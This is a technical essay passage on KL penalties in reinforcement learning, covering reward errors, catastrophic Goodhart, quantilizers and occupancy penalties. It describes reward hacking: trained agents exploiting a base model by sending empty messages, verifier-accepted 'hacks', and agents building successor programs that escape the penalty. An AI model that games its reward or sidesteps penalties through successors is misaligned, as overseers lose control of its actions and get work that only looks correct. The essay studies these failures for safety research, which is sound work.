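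Brekelmans and colleagues also express the adversary's penalty for changing rewards as a constraint that permits only changes for which Σ π0(x) · exp(Δ(x)/β) is at most 1. Under any permitted change, a policy's expected reward is at least its J. The tilted policy therefore guarantees the diner an expected reward of at least 0.620, while always ordering steak guarantees only 0.307. Under the original rewards, the tilted policy's expected reward is 0.269 lower than that of always ordering steak, because the chance of steak falls from 1 to 0.731.

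The paper illustrates the result with an agent in a grid world that earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. A weaker penalty corresponds to a weaker adversary, and with a low enough penalty the agent heads almost straight for the pill.

### Which errors the insurance covers

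The limit on the adversary implies that Δ(x) is at most β · log(1/π0(x)). The adversary can therefore lower the reward by up to 0.69β for an action that the base policy takes half the time, and by up to 13.8β for one that it takes once in a million times. This matches the usual worry that reward models' scores are least reliable on text that the base model rarely produces.

How much protection this gives depends on β. Suppose a reward model overrates some bad replies by 5 and scores everything else correctly, and the base model produces one of these bad replies once in a million times. This error exceeds the limit, but subtracting the constant c = β · log Σ π0(x) · exp(Δ(x)/β) from every Δ(x) brings it within the limit, so the true expected reward is at least J − c. The constant is about 0.0001 at β = 1 and 0.01 at β = 0.5. But it is 1.5 at β = 0.25 and 3.6 at β = 0.1, so most of the protection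 is gone.

In a single choice, an entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty with a uniform base policy only by a constant, but Brekelmans and colleagues warn that the constant changes the guarantee. For the diner, the same derivation with an entropy bonus gives altered rewards of 1.313 for both dishes, more than the original reward for steak. The guarantee therefore can't cover the original rewards, because the diner would then have to expect at least 1.313 from meals worth 1 and 0.

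J also insures against reward errors that may be impossible. On the menu that lists the same steak twice, the adversary can lower the reward of the main course without changing the reward of the special, although both orders bring the same plate. If the reward can only be wrong about meals, the derivation instead gives a penalty on the divergence between lotteries over meals. This problem doesn't arise for a reward model that scores text, because the text is both the action and the outcome.

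However, being unsure about the reward isn't enough to justify J. Suppose the diner thinks the original rewards and the adversary's altered rewards are equally likely to be correct. On average steak is then worth 0.81 and chicken 0.31, so an expected utility maximiser always orders steak. Any fixed probabilities over possible errors average out to a single reward function, and expected reward is linear in the policy, so randomising is no better than always choosing the option with the highest average reward, unless the agent wants to maximise its reward in the worst case.

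The argument also assumes that the adversary can't see which dish the diner draws. If it could, it would be able to lower that dish's reward by 0.693. Every policy would then lose 0.693, and the diner would do best to order steak every time. The assumption is reasonable for reward models, since their errors don't depend on which reply the agent happens to draw.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's multiplier preferences describe a related kind of caution, in an agent that has a probability model of the world but fears that the model is wrong. For each alternative model, the agent takes an option's expected utility and adds a term proportional to the alternative's KL divergence from its own model. It then values the option at the lowest of these totals. The cautious planner with a negative weight on changing the world's chances had preferences of this kind. *Axiomatic Foundations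 of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) gives axioms for them, and shows that Savage's sure-thing principle singles them out from a broader family that allows other penalties. Under this principle, a choice between two options can't depend on what happens in states of the world where both give the same result. But the KL term in multiplier preferences compares beliefs about states that the agent doesn't control, while J penalises the agent's own action probabilities. Strzalecki's axioms therefore don't justify J, and an agent that satisfies them still treats lotteries with known odds as a vNM agent does.

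The adversary result is a good reason to use the penalty when the reward may be wrong in roughly the ways the limit allows. It doesn't make J an expected utility over outcomes, because the smallest of several expected utilities is generally not an expected utility itself.

The reason also depends on some doubt about the reward. An agent that refuses all 100 bad swaps is guaranteed only −69.3, since the adversary could make each refusal worse by 0.693. If refusing might really be that bad, losing 0.50 on average would be a small sacrifice to avoid the risk. But if everyone knows that each swap loses exactly 0.01 and that refusing loses nothing, the agent is giving up reward to insure against an error that can't occur.

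## Large changes in outcome at a small KL cost

Refusing one of those swaps with certainty incurs a KL penalty of 0.693 nats because the base policy refuses half the time. The penalty would be the same whether the swap involved a penny or a house. It depends on how unusual an action is under the base policy, not on what the action does, so an action that changes the world enormously can incur a smaller penalty than one that changes it trivially.

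### What an event costs

Suppose the agent's own choices settle whether some event happens, and the base policy brings it about with probability p0. The cheapest way to raise this to p is to scale up every way of producing the event by one factor and scale down everything else by another. The chain rule then leaves two terms:

KL = p · log( p / p0 ) + (1−p) · log( (1−p) / (1−p0) )

Making an event with base probability p0 certain requires a KL divergence of log(1/p0) from the base policy, which is 13.8 nats if p0 is one in a million. If the base policy misspells a customer's name in one run in a million and deletes the customer's records just as rarely, making either error certain requires the same 13.8 nats.

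Smaller increases in an event's probability add much less KL divergence. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1% adds only 0.08 nats, because the large log ratio occurs only 1% of the time. If the event carries a reward of one million and everything else has reward 0, this change raises the expected reward from 1 to 10,000.

With β = 1, the agent would raise the event's probability well past 1%, since the tilted policy multiplies the event's odds by exp(1,000,000). To keep the probability below 1%, the designer would need a β of at least about 108,000. At that weight, a difference of 1 in reward changes the odds between two actions by about 0.001%, so the agent hardly responds to ordinary rewards.

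If the reward is right, the agent has found something rare and valuable. If the high reward comes from a bug in the reward function, the agent triggers the bug in every run. The KL penalty gives little protection against this, because the imaginary adversary it guards against can lower the reward of a one-in-a-million action by at most 13.8β.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this arithmetic into a theorem. They write the training reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The theorem depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the base policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

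If the reward under the base policy is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, there are policies with an expected reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as you like. To construct one, pick a high threshold t and raise the chance of exceeding it to c/t, for a fixed c. This adds roughly c or more to the expected reward. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the base policy's chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

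For example, let c be 10, and compare a heavy tail where P(t) = 1/t² with a light tail where P(t) = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Raised chance of exceeding t | KL with the heavy tail, in nats | KL with the light tail, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.00000001 | 0.0000002 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, raising the expected reward by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least about 7.6 nats. With the heavy tail, there is no minimum KL divergence for the same increase. The tilted policy is also undefined, because the sum Z is infinite for every β. J then has no maximum, however large the penalty weight.

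Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem from distributions of reward to policies. They assume that the agent's actions fully determine what happens next and that the reward depends only on the final state, as when a language model adds tokens to a text and a reward model scores the result. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, policies whose KL divergence from the base policy approaches zero can earn unlimited reward while their utility ends up no higher than the base policy's. Such a policy behaves like the base policy almost all the time but very rarely produces something with an enormous error. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

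The paper also shows that lowering β raises the expected utility of the optimal policy without limit if the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the utility has no upper limit. Independence is a strong condition, and without it the result can fail even if the error averages zero at every level of utility. In the paper's counterexample, the errors vary for replies of middling quality and are zero for very good and very bad ones. The replies with a high enough reward are then middling ones with large positive errors.

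Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of random token sequences and of text from a Llama chat model mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found only sequences with small rewards and extremely low probabilities. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. A model with a limited text length can produce only finitely many texts, so its reward can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but it could still behave that way up to very large values.

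So these reward models don't seem to have the danger that the theorem describes. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with low divergence exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training on J would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence without limit. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target, as in the early experiments with GPT-2, because the policy can then increase its reward only by making its errors more extreme or its other replies worse. They support this with a toy model but don't prove it. A bounded reward would rule out the problem, but the bound can itself be a mistake. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

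### A base policy that only imitates a trusted one

In these examples the base policy's probabilities were correct by definition. In practice, designers want to keep the agent close to a trusted policy, such as the behaviour of careful people, but they have only a model that predicts it. Cohen and colleagues show why it matters that this model is used in place of the trusted policy.

An agent that stays close to a good imitation of trusted people may still be far from the people themselves. Suppose the people never take some action, but the imitating model gives it a probability of 0.001 to allow for uncertainty. The divergence of the people from the model is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes the action they never take.

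Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave. It gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, then updates on what the people do. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about the people, and any event that has never happened before.
2. Write a second hypothesis that is identical until the event happens and afterwards follows a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
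3. The two have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of past data can favour the first over the second. The second has a lower weight only because its program is longer.
4. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, of the first one's weight. Once the event happens, switching to the high-reward policy therefore costs at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats.

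The extra code has to be long enough to specify the event, the reward function and one number that sets how much reward to aim for, plus a constant length. The KL divergence doesn't depend on how long the agent then pursues the reward, or on whether the people would ever have behaved like that. An agent with a limit on its total divergence can imitate the base policy until something unprecedented happens, and then use the divergence it has left.

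More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred takes more code to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that code grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the agent could get it only by taking control of how it receives reward.

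No real model is an ideal Bayesian, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment, which they describe in the 2024 preprint of their 2025 conference paper. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student. A sentiment classifier rated each of the student's replies between 0 and 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. The base policy was the same Mixtral model, trained only to predict text.

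They first tried a constant penalty per token. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed total divergence in each 256-token conversation. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10.

The 20-nat agents learned to send empty messages. The student replied with empty messages too, which the classifier rated as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the agent's first few messages, because once the conversation had a pattern of empty messages, the base model also predicted more of them. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies, which added another one-off divergence. The 10-nat agents moved towards empty messages but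 only partly succeeded.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agents | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agents | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

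With a KL budget of ten nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does at least once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher kept answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from. If they are right, the base model gave this simple behaviour too high a probability, and the agent exploited the error.

They also lengthened the conversations to 512 tokens without raising the limit on total KL divergence, which halved the divergence per token. The agents with a 20-nat limit sent empty messages more often than before, and the others sent them about as often. They recommend that developers look at total divergence instead of divergence per token.

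The experiment supports part of the theorem by showing that a trained agent can steer a predictive model into a simple, unusual pattern at a small one-off KL cost. It doesn't show that high-reward behaviour is generally simple, since silence is both simple and well rewarded here. The sample is also small, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

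One proposal is to replace the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of still-plausible hypotheses about how the trusted people act, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses gives it. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would, so any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of them. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

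### Changing the answer and leaving the reasoning

The KL penalty on a text is the sum of the penalties on its tokens, so a change confined to a few tokens can add little to the penalty, however long the text is. The majority-vote reward in *Don't Peek at the Answer* depends only on the final answer. The paper argues that the penalty favours changing the answer over changing the reasoning, because each altered reasoning token would add to the penalty without adding reward.

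Suppose that the base model ends with the answer 7 in 1% of its attempts, whatever reasoning comes before. Always answering 7 then costs 4.6 nats, after ten words of reasoning or three thousand. At the paper's β of 0.005, this lowers J by 0.023, while agreement with the majority earns a reward of 1. (The training algorithm rescales rewards, so the comparison is rough.)

The paper's proof is a short verbal argument that doesn't hold in general. Suppose the base model uses two lines of reasoning equally often, and that the first leads to the answer 7 in 99% of cases and the second in 1%. Making 7 certain by changing only the answer gives a KL divergence of 2.31 nats from the base model. The tilted policy also makes 7 certain, but its divergence is only 0.69 nats, mostly because it chooses the first line of reasoning more often. So the penalty favours the change with the smallest total KL divergence,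 which is a change to the answer alone only when no modest change in the reasoning would lead to that answer.

Giving the same answer to every question meets that condition, since little sensible reasoning would support it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* reports that models trained on majority votes ended up giving the same answer to whole batches of different questions. This fits the argument, although the paper didn't separately test whether the form of the penalty was responsible.

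### Errors that the training signal doesn't reveal

A reward can also be wrong in a way that no choice of β corrects. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training in which an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each response. For simplicity, they assume the verifier accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. They call these accepted errors "hacks".

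Moya and colleagues argue that the training record is the same whichever of the accepted responses are hacks. The record contains the prompts, the responses, the verdicts and anything computed from them. If a correct response and a hack were both accepted, and the correct one were the hack instead and vice versa, the record would not change. Any rule based on the record would therefore make the same adjustment in both cases, and if that adjustment reduces hacks in one case, it reduces correct responses in the other. No such rule can guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct responses, and they point out that this includes regularisation such as a KL penalty.

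Suppose 20% of a base model's responses are correct, 5% are hacks that the verifier accepts, and 75% are rejected. Accepted responses all have a reward of 1, so under a KL penalty the tilted policy keeps the base ratio of four correct responses to each hack. With β = 0.1, the verifier accepts almost all of the tilted policy's responses. About 80% of them are correct and 20% are hacks, so hacks are four times as common as in the base model.

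Keeping the proportions fixed is a benefit because expected reward alone doesn't keep them fixed. Moya and colleagues give conditions under which, without a penalty, the share of hacks among accepted responses grows during training. This happens, for example, when the changes that make correct responses more likely increase the likelihood of hacks even more. They propose having somebody check whether some of the accepted responses are actually correct, and adjusting training accordingly. This reversed the trend in a language model where the verifier's reward had risen while correctness fell.

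A base policy that people have shaped can supply some of this missing information. If it rarely produces hacks, the penalty keeps them rare relative to correct responses. But the penalty only preserves information that the base policy already contains.

### Penalising the states an agent visits

An obvious response to policy changes that have a small KL penalty but large effects is to penalise the effects. *Correlated Proxies* does this by replacing the divergence between action probabilities with a divergence between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each state-action pair, with less weight on later times.

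The paper's example is an agent that gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, with a reward that puts too much weight on saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes similar actions to the base policy, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

This is consistent with the chain rule, by which the divergence between lotteries over outcomes is never larger than the divergence between policies. The paper's action penalty is an average per step, so a policy that diverges by 0.01 nats at each step diverges by 10 nats over a thousand steps, which is enough to change outcomes greatly, as shown above.

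*Correlated Proxies* also replaces KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average, under the new policy, of the ratio between the new and the base frequencies, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so χ² rises much faster when rare events become more frequent. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats and a χ² divergence of 100.

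This choice leads to a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the designer's reward and the true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [ gain in designer's reward − √( (1−ρ²) · χ² ) ]

In the example of the million, the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy is 1,000, so raising the event's probability to 1% increases the expected reward by 10 standard deviations. The square root of χ² is also 10. If ρ is close to zero, the two terms nearly cancel, and the improvement that the formula guarantees from exploiting the event is close to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in any reward with finite variance is at most its standard deviation times √χ². No KL limit gives such a bound when rewards are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that their negative result also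 applies to a KL penalty on visited states.

The experiments used five environments:

- Traffic control: a few automated cars drive among human drivers. Rewarding average speed led them to block the on-ramps so that the motorway stayed clear, although the true goal was shorter journeys for everyone.
- Pandemic control: the agent sets lockdown levels, and its reward leaves out some political costs.
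- Glucose control: the insulin example.
- Tomato watering: a robot in a small grid world can stand in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered.
- Language model fine-tuning: a small reward model supplies the reward, and a larger one stands in for the truth.

The table gives the true reward in the first four, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five training runs at the best penalty weight.

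| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

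Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the base policy in all four environments. Penalising differences from the base policy's actions prevented this, but in pandemic and glucose control the agent then hardly improved on the base policy, if at all. Penalising differences from the base policy's combinations of states and actions led to real improvements in all four environments.

Penalising states alone did not always help. In traffic control, it did no better than penalising actions when both penalties used KL, and clearly worse when both used χ² (−2.18 against −1.29). For the language model, each reply is a single action, so the two penalties are equivalent. Action penalties raised its true reward from 16.37 to 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ², a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

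The comparison uses the weight that gave each penalty the highest true reward, which a designer can't see in practice. *Correlated Proxies* partly addresses this by showing that occupancy penalties and χ² penalties performed well over a wider range of weights. Occupancy penalties are harder to apply, though, because designers can't compute occupancy measures directly. The paper estimates the divergence from the output of a second network trained to tell the two policies' states apart.

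### Capping each action's probability

A guarantee about outcomes doesn't require measuring states. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximiser. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

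A quantilizer ranks the available actions by expected reward. It then keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and draws one of these in proportion to its base probability. With q = 0.01, it picks at random from the top 1% of what the base policy might do. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

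E[c] under the quantilizer = Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π0(a) · c(a)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it is under the base policy. This bound holds for every cost function, so the designer doesn't need to know the cost function. If the base policy causes a market crash once in a million runs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand.

This quantilizer can have a KL divergence from the base policy of up to log 100, or 4.6 nats. An agent limited only by a KL divergence of 4.6 nats can raise the probability of the crash to 38%. The limit would keep the crash below 1% only if the crash's probability under the base policy were around 10⁻²⁰². A KL limit restricts outcomes, but the restriction tightens only logarithmically as they become rarer under the base policy.

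The cap has to apply to the whole run, because an agent that may double the probability of each action can make some 20-step sequences about a million times as likely. The bound is also relative to the base policy. If that policy is an imitator that gives a one-in-a-million chance to a disastrous behaviour the trusted people would never choose, the quantilizer may multiply that chance by 100.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even though you haven't checked any of the apples. It also raises the question of how a designer should estimate the base policy's expected error or decide how much risk to accept. The cap also limits what the agent can achieve. If only one action in a million is really good, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it with a probability of at most one in ten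 thousand.

The quantilizer's policy maximises expected reward among all policies that respect the cap. Its objective is an ordinary expected utility over outcomes, with the reward as the utility, and the cap only removes some policies from consideration. The cap does not rank outcomes, but it limits the probability of every outcome, including ones that nobody thought of. A restriction on policies can therefore guarantee something about outcomes without being a preference over them.

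*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) draws a related distinction between consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes, and deontological ones, which score the agent's actions directly, as in training an agent to imitate people. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent that maximises almost any fixed consequentialist objective brings about a catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe. The theorem is about an agent that picks the best of all policies for its reward, so it doesn't apply directly to a quantilizer, or to an agent that maximises J, which scores the agent's action probabilities as well as outcomes.

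### Successors

An agent may also write a program, or train another agent, that keeps acting after the original agent stops. The penalty covers this successor's actions only if the designer counts them along with the agent's own.

If the designer treats the successor as part of the environment, the successor's action probabilities cancel out of the KL penalty over a whole run, just as the environment's transition probabilities do. The agent then incurs a penalty for building the successor but not for anything the successor does.

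Suppose the trader offers the same hundred bad swaps, but each swap now lowers the agent's reward by 10. With the same base policy and β, the agent's best plan is to refuse almost every swap, which gives a J of about −69.3. Now suppose the agent can first write a short program that refuses all offers. The base policy writes this program once in a million runs, so always writing it adds 13.8 nats of KL divergence. The program then refuses all hundred swaps without further penalty. J rises to −13.8, and the tilted policy writes the program almost every time.

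Here the successor does what the designer would have wanted. But the agent avoids the penalty by building the successor, and it would avoid just as much by building one that pursued a faulty reward. Under J, the agent also has no reason to build a successor that stays close to the base policy, since any reward the successor gave up to do so would lower J.

How much KL this would add in practice is uncertain. Writing a long and unusual program could add hundreds of nats. But a base policy that imitates programmers routinely starts other programs, and any program with the right effect will do, so the KL depends on the total base probability of all such programs. These arguments concern which policies score well under J, not whether training would find them. Cohen and colleagues and *Correlated Proxies* tested only agents that took every action themselves, so their experiments don't show whether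 a trained agent would find such a strategy.

The designer could count the successor's actions as the agent's own, but would then need to recognise successors and have a base policy to compare them with. The quantilizer's bound requires neither, provided that the measure of harm includes everything that follows from an action. The base policy's expected harm then includes harm from any successors it might build, and the quantilizer can multiply that by at most 1/q. The proof covers one capped choice and doesn't make the successor a quantilizer. A penalty on visited states would also register the successor's effects, but only if the successor acts on something the designer has included in the state, which a program running on somebody else's computer might not do.
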